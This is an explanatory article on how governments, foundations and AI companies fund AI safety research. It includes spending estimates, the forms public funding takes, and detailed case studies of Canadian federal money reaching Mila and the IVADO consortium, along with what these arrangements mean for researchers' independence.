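# Government funding of AI safety research and its effect on research independence

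## Who pays for AI safety research, and what independence means

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from AI systems, including harm from misuse, malfunction or people losing control of a system. One part of it, alignment research, tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Other parts test models for dangerous abilities, examine how they work inside, or protect them against tampering. Until about 2023, charitable donors and a few AI companies paid for most of this work. National governments now fund it too, through university consortia, research institutes, state laboratories and funds shared with other donors. Governments differ from the other funders because they also regulate AI, buy it and promote their own national AI industries.

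### What each kind of payer spends

Foundation funding is the easiest to trace. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for grant-seekers last updated on 1 November 2026, lists thirteen funders. The amounts it lists add up to about $566 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Seven of the funders account for nearly all of both totals.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the 2026 figure rests on |
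|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409m | $1bn | An allocation to catastrophic risks, a heading wider than AI |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | An estimate; the foundation has published no list of these grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Recruitment material that Longview has since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | An upper limit for all its giving, including animal welfare |
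| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | A job advertisement from August 2026 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Published recommendations from its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Its own forecast for its first round |

The 2025 column is much more reliable than the other, though it has gaps. Its figure for Coefficient Giving is the sum of two public grant lists, which lag behind the foundation's actual spending. Coefficient says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building, more than the $324 million on its main AI list. By autumn 2026 the same two lists showed about $287 million for that year, well short of $1 billion, but they omitted at least one grant of $160 million. The bulletin also counts some money twice, because funders give to one another. Funding is more concentrated than the thirteen rows suggest. Cari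 Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, supply most of Coefficient's money, and Moskovitz put another $29 million into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round.

The OpenAI Foundation is hard to classify because it is a charity in form but owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its wealth depends on the value of an AI company. It has also pledged far more than it has granted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international panel of experts, records a pledge of $25 billion to causes that include technical work on making society resilient to AI. The bulletin puts the foundation's AI safety grants in 2025 at zero.

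AI companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, so outsiders count safety staff instead. For a March 2026 Bloomberg column, the London business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, a little over 3%, according to the column as published in Mint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* The count included temporary fellows and even people who look for security flaws in return for a bounty. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the count was too low but declined to provide a corrected figure.

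*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, used a different method and reached a much lower count than Glass.ai, estimating that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have 85 full-time technical safety staff in total. Its author used an AI search tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated the size of each team. The survey puts the whole field at about 1,100 people, a little over half of them technical. One commenter who does technical safety research at a university objected that this counts people at organisations that label their work "AI safety" and misses many academics who do the same work under another name. At an illustrative cost of $1 million per person per year, Glass.ai's higher count would mean the four companies spend roughly $370 million a year on safety staff.

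Computing power may cost them more than staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of the computing the company used for AI research and development in the week of 13–20 July 2026. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) cites the company's stock market filing, which puts its spending on computing and infrastructure at $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Six per cent of that would be about $540 million. This is a ceiling, since much of the computing serves customers, and it assumes that the July week was typical and relies on Anthropic's own judgement of what counts as safety work. Even half that rate over a full year would come close to everything the bulletin records for foundations in 2025.

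Other percentages in circulation are promises, proposals or assumptions. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that gives 5% of its computing to safety, but that figure is a starting assumption, not a measurement of any real company. Gan also notes that OpenAI pledged in 2023 that over four years it would devote 20% of the computing it had already secured to aligning systems more capable than people. The team behind the pledge dissolved within a year, according to Mint. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* instead measures published research, using a language model to sort each company's publications by title. The comparison is shaky because Google DeepMind's list is an index of papers, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's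 are closer to a company blog.

Companies spend much less on research by outsiders. The AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic partners set up in late 2023, had a total of just over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. By late 2026 it appeared to be winding down.

Figures for governments are the weakest. Existing comparisons cover state AI safety institutes and date mostly from 2024. According to veda.ng, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put most institutes at around $10 million a year and Britain's, now the UK AI Security Institute, at about £50 million. The international network of institutes had ten members, so nine at $10 million plus the British one would total roughly $155 million a year. This estimate is crude because it assumes that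 Kenya spends as much as the United States and that every member had a budget. The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers on AI* noted that France and Japan had yet to announce one.

The sum also leaves out public money that never passes through an institute, such as science council grants to universities, defence research and most of what China spends. This money could easily exceed the institutes' budgets. The US government alone put $1.5 billion into non-defence academic AI research in 2021, though the figure does not separate safety from other work. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that Google spent as much on DeepMind alone that year. So companies and foundations each probably spend several times what state institutes do, while the full public total remains unknown. All three spend little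 compared with the $33.9 billion that private investors put into generative AI in 2024.

### The forms public money takes

A government's influence over the research it funds depends heavily on the form of the funding, which determines who chooses the question and who can stop the money.

Core funding pays an institute's running costs, such as salaries and buildings, usually for several years at a time. Many policy-linked institutes rely on it. These are research bodies outside a ministry that depend on government money or carry out a government mandate, such as the Alan Turing Institute in Britain or Mila, the AI institute in Montréal. The institute's leaders choose the research questions within a mandate agreed with the ministry. The ministry seldom stops core funding midway, but it decides whether to renew it, so an institute with a large staff to pay will think about renewal long before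 the funding ends.

In a competitive grant programme, the agency chooses a theme, researchers propose projects on problems they choose within it, and reviewers rank the proposals. AI Forge, a joint programme of the US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, works this way. It invites US universities to propose work on interpretability (finding out how a model arrives at its outputs), control, robustness and assurance, with awards of about $1.5 million over one year. The UK AI Security Institute's seed grants for protecting critical parts of society go up to £200,000 each. Funding is at arm's length when ministers set only the budget and broad aims and leave the choice of projects to others. An agency can normally end a grant if the recipient breaks its terms, and US federal awards commonly also let the agency end a grant that no longer fits its priorities.

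A contribution agreement is a Canadian contract under which the recipient must meet set conditions and report on them, unlike an unconditional grant. The recipient usually drafts the plan of work and the department approves it, so the two negotiate the research question. The department pays in instalments and can withhold the next one if the recipient misses a condition. The effect on independence depends largely on the conditions. Having to report each year on students trained leaves researchers free to choose their questions, but having to form a set number of partnerships with industry pushes them towards questions that industry cares about.

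Under a research contract, the government is a customer. It writes the specification, a team delivers the study, and the contract may give the government a say over whether the results are published. Governments often keep the right to cancel for their own convenience and pay only for the work done so far.

A government can change or end the work of an in-house laboratory without breaking a contract. The UK AI Security Institute, for instance, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its managers choose projects within a remit that ministers set and can widen, narrow or end. In return, its researchers get access to things outsiders seldom see, such as official secrets and companies' unreleased models.

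Gifts in kind are the hardest form of funding to value. A government may offer time on a public supercomputer, access to data or help from its staff. A committee normally allots the computing time, and the allotment expires on a fixed date. Applicants choose the question, but computing time cannot pay a salary, so it suits people whose questions need large experiments and does little for a philosopher or a lawyer. Companies also make gifts in kind to public programmes. This is a type of co-funding, in which companies or foundations add money, computing time or model access to a public programme. In October 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA committed computing to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps on their own. NVIDIA itself valued the computing at $250 million over five years.

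### What research independence means

Research independence means that researchers are free to choose their questions, reach their own findings, and publish or speak about them. A researcher can have some of these freedoms without the others. Staff of a state laboratory may reach their own findings on a question that a minister chose, but be barred from publishing them. A professor with a generous grant may choose any topic and publish everything, yet hesitate to criticise the funder in a newspaper.

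Private funding can also put a grantee's freedom to speak at risk. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant it had recommended for one individual, citing his public statements, which it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". According to Manifund, an earlier grant to him had already been paid.

Funding can influence research in two ways that are easy to confuse. An agenda effect is a change in which questions researchers study, even if every study is honest. A sponsorship effect is a tendency for studies to produce results or conclusions that suit the funder. Suppose a finance ministry plans to put chatbots in its tax offices and pays ten university teams to measure how often chatbots answer tax questions correctly. All ten do careful work and publish it, but nobody studies whether tax clerks stop checking the answers, because no grant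 covered that. This is an agenda effect. Now suppose the ministry and a consumer charity each pay for five trials of the same chatbot. There is a sponsorship effect if the ministry's trials report more favorable results on average.

No one in the second case needs to have lied. The ministry may have hired teams that already liked chatbots, or the teams may have picked easier test questions without much thought. An outsider can at least detect the difference by comparing the ten trials. The agenda effect is harder to detect because the missing study was never done, so there is no paper to examine. The only way to see the gap is to work out what the teams would have studied with a different funder. This kind of influence is ordinary. Khan, Sauve and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, observe that research funders help decide which studies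 happen, how they are done, and who does them.

### The case for public money and the case for worry

One argument for public funding is that companies have little reason to fund exploratory safety research, which is expensive at the outset and also benefits competitors who paid nothing. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that companies probably undersupply such research and that public grants remain essential. *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists to rank research priorities in AI reliability and security, argues that governments are in a unique position to spend more in areas such as supply chain security, where the need is great but $10 million over two years would not achieve much. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, companies also favour alignment and pre-release testing, and give less attention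 to problems such as bias once people are using a model.

Governments that fund AI safety research have interests of their own, and a ministry with money in the AI industry may prefer research that makes AI easier to sell over research that gives reasons to delay it. OMFIF's *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus* (2024) describes Canada's plan for its Canadian AI Safety Institute as intended both to guard against the risks of advanced AI and to secure the country's place as a potential leader in developing it. Britain, which pays for one of the largest state safety institutes, launched a £500 million fund in April 2026 to help British AI companies grow and compete, according to Global Government Forum's *Governments of UK and Canada announce plans to secure AI sovereignty* (2026). BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* presents Canada's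 C$1 million for British-led alignment research as part of a push for both responsible development and rapid, widespread adoption.

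## How Canadian public money reaches Mila

Canada launched a national AI strategy in 2017, and Mila has received federal money under it since. Mila is a non-profit institute that grew out of a partnership between the Université de Montréal and McGill University. It specialises in deep learning, the technique behind most current AI systems, and its founder, Yoshua Bengio, directed its research until March 2025. Its professors generally hold their posts at a university and belong to Mila as members. Federal money may therefore pass through a department, a charity, an institute and a university before it reaches a student, and different people decide how to use it at each stage.

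### From the budget to the institute

The federal government decides how much to spend, for how long and for what broad purpose, and announces this in a budget or an autumn economic statement. Parliament then approves the money. Budget 2017 put C$125 million into the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy. Budget 2021 renewed it with C$443.8 million to 2031, and the 2024 Fall Economic Statement added C$174 million. These totals appear in *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the industry department that oversees the strategy.

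In June 2026 the government launched a new national strategy, AI for All, which ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* sets out in full. The two documents confirm every sum in the table below, which covers funding for Mila and its sister institutes, Amii in Edmonton and the Vector Institute in Toronto.

| Announced in | Amount | Purpose | Years | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
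| Budget 2017 | C$125m | Recruiting researchers, training, the three institutes | 2017–2022 | CIFAR, which led this phase |
| Budget 2021 | C$208m | Research chairs, training, academic centres at the institutes | 2021–2031 | CIFAR |
| Budget 2021 | C$60m | Commercialisation, up to C$20m per institute | 2021–2026 | The three institutes |
| Budget 2021 | C$40m | Computing for AI researchers | 2022–2027 | Digital Research Alliance of Canada |
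| Fall Economic Statement 2024 | C$24m | More for the institutes' commercialisation work | Three years from 2025–26 | The three institutes |
| AI for All, 2026 | C$130m | Commercialisation, including support for company founders | No dates in the strategy | The three institutes |

In the first phase, CIFAR, the charity that distributes federal AI research money, used the funds to attract and train researchers. Budget 2021 added a second aim, which ISED calls commercialisation, of turning research into products and helping businesses use AI. From then on, the institutes received federal money through CIFAR for research and directly from ISED for work with industry.

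ISED turns each sum into a contribution agreement with the recipient, and this is where the broad purpose becomes a list of duties. Mila's agreement for commercialisation is worth C$28 million and runs from April 2021 to March 2027, according to the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* database. That matches the C$20 million ceiling from Budget 2021 plus an equal third of the C$24 million that followed. ISED expects five results in return:

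- Mila supports projects with businesses, health organisations and charities.
- The projects create new innovations.
- They make partner organisations better able to develop, use or sell AI.
- The partners' employees learn new skills.
- The projects bring economic and social benefits.

None of the five expected results concerns scientific papers or safety research. The programme behind the agreement also has the stated purpose of encouraging responsible AI grounded in human rights, but none of the results measures progress towards it.

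ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) also lists the department's numerical targets. ISED wanted the three institutes to reach 450 engagements with partners by 2026, and they reported 907 in 2024–25 alone. Its target for collaborative projects on the effects of AI on society was two a year, and the institutes ran between 14 and 25. The gap between the two targets shows that the department cared more about partner engagements, but the low target for societal projects did not stop the institutes from running several times as many as ISED had asked for.

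As conditions of funding, each institute should also raise about half its revenue from non-federal sources and spend no more than 15% of the federal contribution on running costs. The revenue condition matters more for independence, because the institute has to interest a province, companies or donors in its work. ISED therefore influences who else funds Mila, as well as how Mila spends federal money.

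A second Government of Canada record shows a separate agreement to contribute C$19.7 million to Mila from 2025 to 2029 for a computing cluster that researchers and industry will share. Under this agreement, the department decides what to buy and leaves the choice of experiments to the users.

Mila's managers decide which companies to advise, which courses to run and which staff to hire with the commercialisation money. Professors have little reason to notice this money unless they want to work with a company or start one. Their laboratories get most of their money through the other route.

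### CIFAR and the research chairs

ISED's agreement with CIFAR covers C$208 million over ten years, and the largest part pays for the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. Each chair gives a professor research funding for a fixed term. The professor keeps a university post and joins one of the three institutes.

The institutes nominate candidates and an outside committee reviews them. Research Money's *CIFAR unveils first cohort of AI chairs* describes this procedure for the first 29 chairs. The committee included scientists from Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and Facebook as well as Stanford and Princeton. No minister or civil servant took part, so the programme fits the usual meaning of arm's length, but scientists from technology companies helped judge which academics should receive Canadian public money. The committee still existed when ISED carried out its evaluation.

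Each chair comes with five years of dedicated funding for research and student training (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR welcomes new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*). Members of the first cohort also received a personal stipend. In May 2026 CIFAR awarded C$24 million to 42 professors, an average of about C$570,000 each, or C$114,000 a year if spread evenly over the five years. That would pay for a few doctoral students, and the professor decides whom to hire and what they work on. In an ISED survey of the chairs, 85% named the freedom to recruit researchers and students as a benefit of the programme, more than any other benefit.

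CIFAR awarded the last of the programme's C$162.2 million in May 2026, bringing the number of chairs to 143 (Hemmadi, 2026, *Canada's AI research program names final batch of professors*). Of the 42 awards, 20 were new chairs and 22 were renewals, according to BetaKit's *Canada injects millions into AI research program amid "global war" for talent*. Amii's *Canada builds on its AI research strength with $24M investment* (2026) counts 32 of the 42 at Amii, so Mila got little from this round. In the year to late 2025, however, 14 Mila professors had their chairs renewed and one received a new chair.

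Judging by the list of names, a professor's views on AI risk seem to have little effect on selection for the programme. One renewal went to David Duvenaud, who works on AI safety at the University of Toronto. Another went to Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia, who recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company trying to build AI that can improve itself. Two names are too few to show that the selection is even-handed, but they do show that one public programme can support both a safety researcher and a founder whose product many safety researchers would regard as dangerous.

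ISED's survey offers the best evidence on whether the money changes what professors study, although it has weaknesses. Of 120 chairs, 72 replied. 42% said their research would not have happened without CIFAR's support, and about half said its scope, quality or timing would have suffered. 65% said their involvement with CIFAR's networks and programmes had influenced the direction of their research. This suggests that the funding affects research agendas, but the chairs were answering the department that pays for their chairs, so they had a reason to say the money mattered. "Influenced" could also describe either a professor who changed subject to please a funder or one who heard a good talk at CIFAR's annual meeting and started a project with the speaker. The second seems more likely, because 77% valued contact with other chairs and 83% said CIFAR had helped them find academic collaborators.

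Safety research may have benefited from the loose funding terms. Interviewees told evaluators that stable five-year funding let researchers move quickly into new subjects, such as AI safety. A professor with a chair could switch to safety research without waiting for a government call for proposals on the subject.

The arrangement is weakest when its funding comes up for renewal. In July 2025 CIFAR and the three institutes asked the government for another C$186 million to extend the programme to 2036, and warned that Canada would soon have no means of recruiting more AI researchers. Instead of agreeing at once, the government said it would update the whole national strategy, and the chairs waited for most of a year. Elissa Strome, who runs the strategy at CIFAR, told Hemmadi that every existing chair had funding until at least March 2027. Without the talks about a new strategy, she said,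 "we would be in trouble". The committee that chooses the professors therefore depends on the government to renew the programme, and the government made that decision as part of a plan with much wider economic aims.

### What AI for All asks of the institutes

AI for All promises to raise the number of chairs to nearly 200 but gives no funding figure for the increase. It starts from 130 chairs, whereas University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization* starts from 143, the total after May. Starting from 143, the expansion is closer to 55 professors than 70.

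The only sum the strategy specifies for the institutes is C$130 million for commercialisation. The Prime Minister's Office described AI for All as a five-year plan. If the C$130 million covers all five years, the institutes will share C$26 million a year, about twice the C$12 million a year that Budget 2021 gave them for the same purpose. Their duties are also growing, as ISED now wants them to work with venture capital firms to turn more of their discoveries into Canadian companies, and to write guides for using AI in particular industries.

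The strategy funds safety separately. Its C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute appears in a chapter on protecting Canadians, while the C$130 million appears in one on building up Canadian companies. AI for All describes safe AI models developed in Canada as a possible export that could become leading solutions "if developed appropriately and scaled commercially".

Recipients also influence the government, as the drafting of the strategy shows. Robert Asselin, who heads U15 Canada, an association of research universities, told University Affairs that the AI minister and his team had consulted him while writing it. Cam Linke, the chief executive of Amii, sits on the federal Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence. Both men praised the expansion of the chairs, but David Hornsby, a vice-provost at Carleton University, said he would have liked more recognition of the need for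 human decision-making.

Governments routinely consult the people who will carry out a programme, and it would be odd to write a research strategy without researchers. But this means an institute's leaders negotiate their own funding while they advise on policy, which gives them a reason to describe their work in terms the government already likes.

### Mila's income

Mila had total income of C$57.2 million and expenses of C$54.7 million in the year covered by *Leading in a New Era*, its impact report from late 2025. The income came from government grants, industry contracts, rent and other sources, and included an accounting entry that spreads past contributions for equipment and buildings over several years.

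A closer breakdown of the government money comes from the Investigative Journalism Foundation, which publishes the amounts from a federal registration of July 2025. They add up to C$21.2 million:

| Public source | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR | C$7.87m | 37% |
| Québec's economy ministry | C$7.24m | 34% |
| ISED | C$5.87m | 28% |
| National Research Council Canada | C$0.12m | under 1% |
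| City of Montréal | C$0.12m | under 1% |

CIFAR's own money for Mila comes largely from ISED, so about C$13.9 million of this is federal, which would be roughly a quarter of Mila's C$57.2 million income. ISED's evaluators put Mila's non-federal revenue at 53%, which leaves a much higher federal share of 47%. The two calculations probably cover different years or treat money for equipment differently, and the safest reading is that the federal government provides between a quarter and a half of Mila's income. Either way, it is Mila's largest public funder, and a cut by a single ministry would hurt Mila without closing it.

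Québec is Mila's second government funder. It pledged up to C$80 million over five years from 2018, and more recently granted C$36 million from a C$7.5 billion innovation strategy, according to BetaKit's *Québec government invests $36 million to sustain Mila's AI research*. The strategy's aims, such as higher productivity and more commercial use of public research, are close to Ottawa's. When Québec announced the grant, Mila's chief executive, Valérie Pisano, said that the institute would make responsible AI "a unique competitive advantage". Having two government funders therefore gives Mila limited protection. If one lost interest, the other might keep paying, but both would ask for much the same thing.

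Mila's income from companies is harder to establish. ISED puts private money at 23% of revenue across all the organisations that the federal strategy supports, which is at best a rough guide to Mila. Mila had 176 partner organisations in late 2025, 49 of them new that year, and counted 382 projects and engagements with 227 organisations. More than 100 of its students did internships in industry. Mozilla, a recent partner, wants to work with Mila on open-source AI. CIFAR's list of chairs also gives company affiliations for two Mila professors, one at ServiceNow and the other at Google Brain and a start-up called Reliant AI. Hugo Larochelle, who became Mila's scientific director in September 2025, previously led Google's AI research laboratory in Montréal.

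In January 2026 Mila launched the Venture Scientist Fund with Inovia Capital, a Canadian investment firm. According to Mila (2026), the fund aims to raise US$100 million and invest in about 55 companies that grow out of Canadian university research. It works inside the start-up programmes of all three institutes and can approach researchers before their company formally exists. AI for All approvingly describes the fund as a way to keep talent and inventions in Canada.

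The fund could alter a professor's choices more than any clause in a contribution agreement. A chair pays the same whether the research leads to a product or to a warning about one, but an investor can make money only from the product. It is unclear how often Mila's researchers will face that choice. The fund is new, and 55 companies spread over several universities would involve only a small part of Mila's 197 professors and more than 1,200 student researchers. Critics of Montréal's AI network had objected to its closeness to industry long before the fund existed.

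### How much of the work is safety

Mila does not say what share of its budget, staff or 657 research projects goes to safety. It lists trustworthy AI models as one of eight areas where it wants to have an impact; others include economic prosperity and sustainable technology. In 2025 it opened an AI Safety Studio, one of three teams that turn research into working tools. The studio's first project deals with people in psychological distress who misuse chatbots. In its response to AI for All, Mila said the studio and the Canadian AI Safety Institute would help Canada guide AI responsibly.

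Two sums in the impact report directly concern safety. Donors gave nearly C$2 million for Bengio's work on AI safety, public policy and risk reduction. Mila also spent C$2.55 million on LawZero, the non-profit safety organisation that Bengio started there in 2025, and kept both that spending and the matching income out of its main accounts. The two sums total about C$4.5 million, equivalent to 8% of Mila's income, though they may overlap. Neither is part of the federal commercialisation money or of the chairs.

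The true share could be well above 8%, since professors also do safety research in their own laboratories on grants with no safety label. One Mila group has traced false answers to particular patterns of activity inside language models, and another has built an image dataset for training political deepfake detectors. Whether such work counts as safety research depends on the definition. ISED's evaluators describe AI safety as practices and principles that make AI benefit humanity and minimise potential harm, which is broad enough to include much medical imaging research. A definition limited to loss of control and catastrophic misuse would exclude most of Mila's published highlights, such as a search for new refrigerants, satellite maps of farmland and a study of how doctors diagnose autism.

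### The government's own evaluation

ISED's Audit and Evaluation Branch reviewed the second phase of the strategy up to March 2025, using programme data, five surveys and interviews with 38 people. Six were managers at ISED, and the other 32 ran or governed organisations that received the money, held chairs or sat on CIFAR's committees. All 38 had some stake in the programme, which is a reason to be cautious about their praise and fairly confident in their complaints.

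Many of the research targets were easy to meet. The number of active research teams at the institutes rose from 175 in 2021–22 to 360 in 2023–24. Chairs supervised 310 graduates in 2023–24, against a target of 160. Canada did worse on its international standing. Its share of the world's most elite AI researchers fell from 10% in 2019 to 3% in 2022, according to the Paulson Institute, an American think tank. Canada kept adding researchers in those years, but other countries added them faster. It also came third in a Stanford University index of national AI strength, missing its target of second. The evaluators blamed slow adoption and commercialisation for Canada's fall in such rankings, which helps explain why AI for All puts so much weight on both.

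The main complaint about governance was poor coordination. Links between the parts of the strategy were mostly informal, and some people mistakenly thought that CIFAR had a mandate to coordinate all Canadian AI. Staff turnover at ISED made the agreements harder to manage. Most stages of the computing programme ran one to two years late, partly because the institutes wanted quick access to the machines while ISED and the Digital Research Alliance insisted on extra steps to make the sharing fair.

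The evaluators recommended closer cooperation among the programmes, and interviewees wanted ISED to take a stronger role. That would probably reduce duplication, but it would also bring the department closer to decisions that CIFAR and the institutes now make themselves, a drawback the evaluators did not assess. None of the evaluation's eleven questions covered whether researchers felt free to choose their subjects or to criticise the government. Interviewees did ask for longer federal commitments and more freedom in spending, which the chairs already have and the commercialisation agreements mostly lack.

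International work on responsible AI is one clear case in the evaluation of a subject that the agreements left out. When the government planned the second phase, it did not foresee how international the debate would become, and it set aside little money for taking part. CIFAR and the institutes took part anyway and covered the cost from their own budgets. The evaluators recommended that ISED look for ways to fund CIFAR's international work in this area, provided it fits the department's other AI programmes.

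## How IVADO distributes a federal research grant

IVADO, the Institute for Data Valorization, is a consortium of five universities: the Université de Montréal, which leads it, Polytechnique Montréal, HEC Montréal, Université Laval and McGill University. By its own count, it has more than 2,000 researchers, who work for these universities and for affiliated research centres and hospitals. Some also belong to Mila, and in 2024 Yoshua Bengio was scientific director of both. Unlike Mila, IVADO gets federal money through a single large grant that the Université de Montréal won for the group in a national competition. IVADO now uses the grant to run its own competitions.

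### How the federal fund chooses

IVADO's grant comes from the Canada First Research Excellence Fund, which the federal government created in 2014. The fund spends about C$200 million a year and is run by a joint secretariat of Canada's three federal research agencies, which cover health, science and engineering, and the social sciences and humanities. According to the fund's *Application process*, only universities and colleges may apply, and each may lead only one bid per competition. A university must therefore choose which of its fields to put forward before any outside reviewer sees a proposal.

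Each bid must match at least one of five federal priority areas, which are so broad (one is "Technologically Advanced Canada") that they exclude very little AI research. The judges apply a stricter test to the strongest bids, separating them by their potential to produce world-leading research in areas of long-term economic advantage for Canada. A team that wanted to prevent AI disasters would therefore have to make an economic case for its work.

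Reviewers from several countries first comment on the bid's science and its relevance to Canada. Applicants may suggest up to 20 reviewers, at least five of them from the private sector, but the secretariat makes the final choice. A multidisciplinary panel then rates each bid on its scientific merit, its strategic relevance and the quality of its plans. A selection board can revise the panel's ratings for relevance and planning but not its rating for science, according to the Canada First Research Excellence Fund's *Guidelines for Selection Board Members*. The presidents of the three agencies and the deputy ministers, or top civil servants, of the industry and health departments check that the process was rigorous and give final approval to the board's choices.

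This is mostly an arm's-length system because ministers do not choose the winners and civil servants cannot change the scientific scores, but government officials have a larger role in it than in the CIFAR chairs. In the 2022 competition, 33 institutions requested a total of C$3.5 billion, and 11 of them shared about C$1.4 billion. The Université de Montréal received C$124,580,996, the fifth-largest award listed in the Canada First Research Excellence Fund's *2022 Competition*.

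The winner of a Canada First Research Excellence Fund grant receives quarterly payments for seven years, provided Parliament approves the money. Every year it must submit accounts and a progress report, measured against targets from its own bid, and payments stop if a report is missing. At the end of the fourth year the secretariat reviews the whole programme and may bring in outside experts. If the results are poor, the steering committee can end the grant. The winner also needs approval before it adds or drops a research objective, or moves more than 20% of the planned spending on a budget item. If progress is disappointing, the secretariat may send an observer to the programme's governing committees.

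### Two awards

IVADO grew out of a project called Data Serving Canadians, for which the Université de Montréal won C$93 million from this fund in 2016. The fund does not renew grants, so past winners have to compete again with a new plan. In April 2023, IVADO announced that it had won C$124.5 million for R3AI, an effort to make AI robust, reasoning and responsible (IVADO, 2023). IVADO uses "robust" for AI that rests on sound models, "reasoning" for AI that can explain itself and handle cause and effect, and "responsible" for AI that is ethical and inclusive.

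The winning bid mainly aimed to make AI cope better with conditions unlike those in its training data and to study how organisations can adopt AI responsibly. The researchers would apply this work to discovering molecules, dealing with environmental emergencies and improving health systems, according to *Université de Montréal*, the Canada First Research Excellence Fund's summary of the bid. When the Government of Canada (2023) publicised the award, it called R3AI an investment in responsible AI and in Canada's position as a world leader.

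### What the C$500 million counts

IVADO said in 2023 that the grant would help generate a total of C$500 million over seven years. HEC Montréal's *IVADO's R3AI project receives $124.5 million grant from Canada First* (2023) attributed that total to the partners' "leverage effect". IVADO's leaflet *Moteur d'une IA robuste, raisonnante et responsable* (2024) gave a total of C$570.5 million, made up of the C$124.5 million federal grant and C$446 million from the five universities and about 150 research centres, companies, public bodies and non-profits. The partners would therefore add about C$3.60 for every federal dollar.

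Not all of that is new cash. The Canada First Research Excellence Fund's *2022 Competition Letter of Intent Instructions* define a partner as any organisation that will contribute money or in-kind goods and services. A partner counts as "secured" once it has committed to contribute, even without a formal agreement. Bidders also list what their own universities will contribute. The C$446 million may thus include staff time, equipment and money that the universities would have spent on AI anyway, much of it ultimately from the province of Québec. Bidders had reason to count generously, because the judges scored their ability to attract resources from others.

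Contributions from companies look much smaller so far. IVADO's *Opening remarks*, the introduction to its 2023–24 report, records that companies had invested C$8.4 million in joint research projects since April 2023. If that took about twenty months, the same pace would bring in about C$35 million over seven years, or 8% of the C$446 million. Companies may also contribute in other ways, which this estimate leaves out. The C$500 million is best read as a forecast of everything the partners will put into the programme, and only the federal C$124.5 million is certain to be cash.

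### IVADO as a funder

IVADO spends part of the grant on new professors. In 2023 it planned 48 posts across the five universities. IVADO's *Professors shaping the future of artificial intelligence in Canada* (2025) gives the target as "more than 40" and reports that 30 had been filled by November 2025. A scientific committee selects the candidates, and each new professor receives up to C$300,000 to start a laboratory, so start-up money for 48 would total at most C$14.4 million. Under the federal rules, the grant can pay new professors' salaries, but the universities are expected to take over in time. Professors in permanent posts keep their jobs after the grant ends, so these posts are probably the most independent part of R3AI.

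The research clusters include more people but have little funding per person. Each brings together researchers from several universities around one theme. Ten clusters share C$30 million over seven years among 176 leaders and researchers, an average of about C$24,000 per person per year. By comparison, federal rules allow the universities to spend up to a quarter of the grant, or C$31 million, on indirect costs such as renting or renovating laboratories.

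IVADO did not hold an open competition for the first clusters. Its scientific leaders consulted its members for several months, and in March 2024 IVADO (2024) named 35 people to lead ten themes:

- AI and neuroscience
- machine learning
- language processing
- implementation and governance
- ethics, diversity and Indigenous engagement
- molecules and materials
- the environment
- health systems
- supply chains
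- AI safety and alignment

Safety was a late addition to the programme. On the day of the award, IVADO (2023) referred to nine research groups and named eight, none of them on safety. The ninth was probably the group on implementation. The summary of the bid has no safety theme either. Luc Vinet, IVADO's chief executive, has said the team conceived the programme before the major language models arrived. The tenth cluster, on safety, went to Bengio, Chris Pal of Polytechnique Montréal and Dhanya Sridhar of the Université de Montréal. Bengio was by then warning publicly about the risks of advanced AI, so the idea more likely came from the researchers than from a ministry. Because the grant funded a broad programme, they had room to take up a subject their bid had barely touched.

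IVADO also adds money to other funders' programmes. According to its *Canada France partnership to support research on artificial intelligence* (2025), it gave five Canadian researchers an extra C$20,000 a year for three years in a joint Canadian and French competition on generative AI and on the safety and security of embedded AI (AI built into devices). That comes to C$300,000. The French and Canadian agencies had already set the competition's subject.

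### The June 2026 call

IVADO switched to open competition for the next round. IVADO (2026) announced up to C$20 million for 8 to 12 clusters, running from March 2027 to February 2030, with up to C$1.95 million for each. Together, the selected clusters must cover all ten existing themes, and IVADO may add up to three new ones. It is unclear whether the C$20 million is part of the earlier C$30 million. If it is, the first round cost only about C$10 million.

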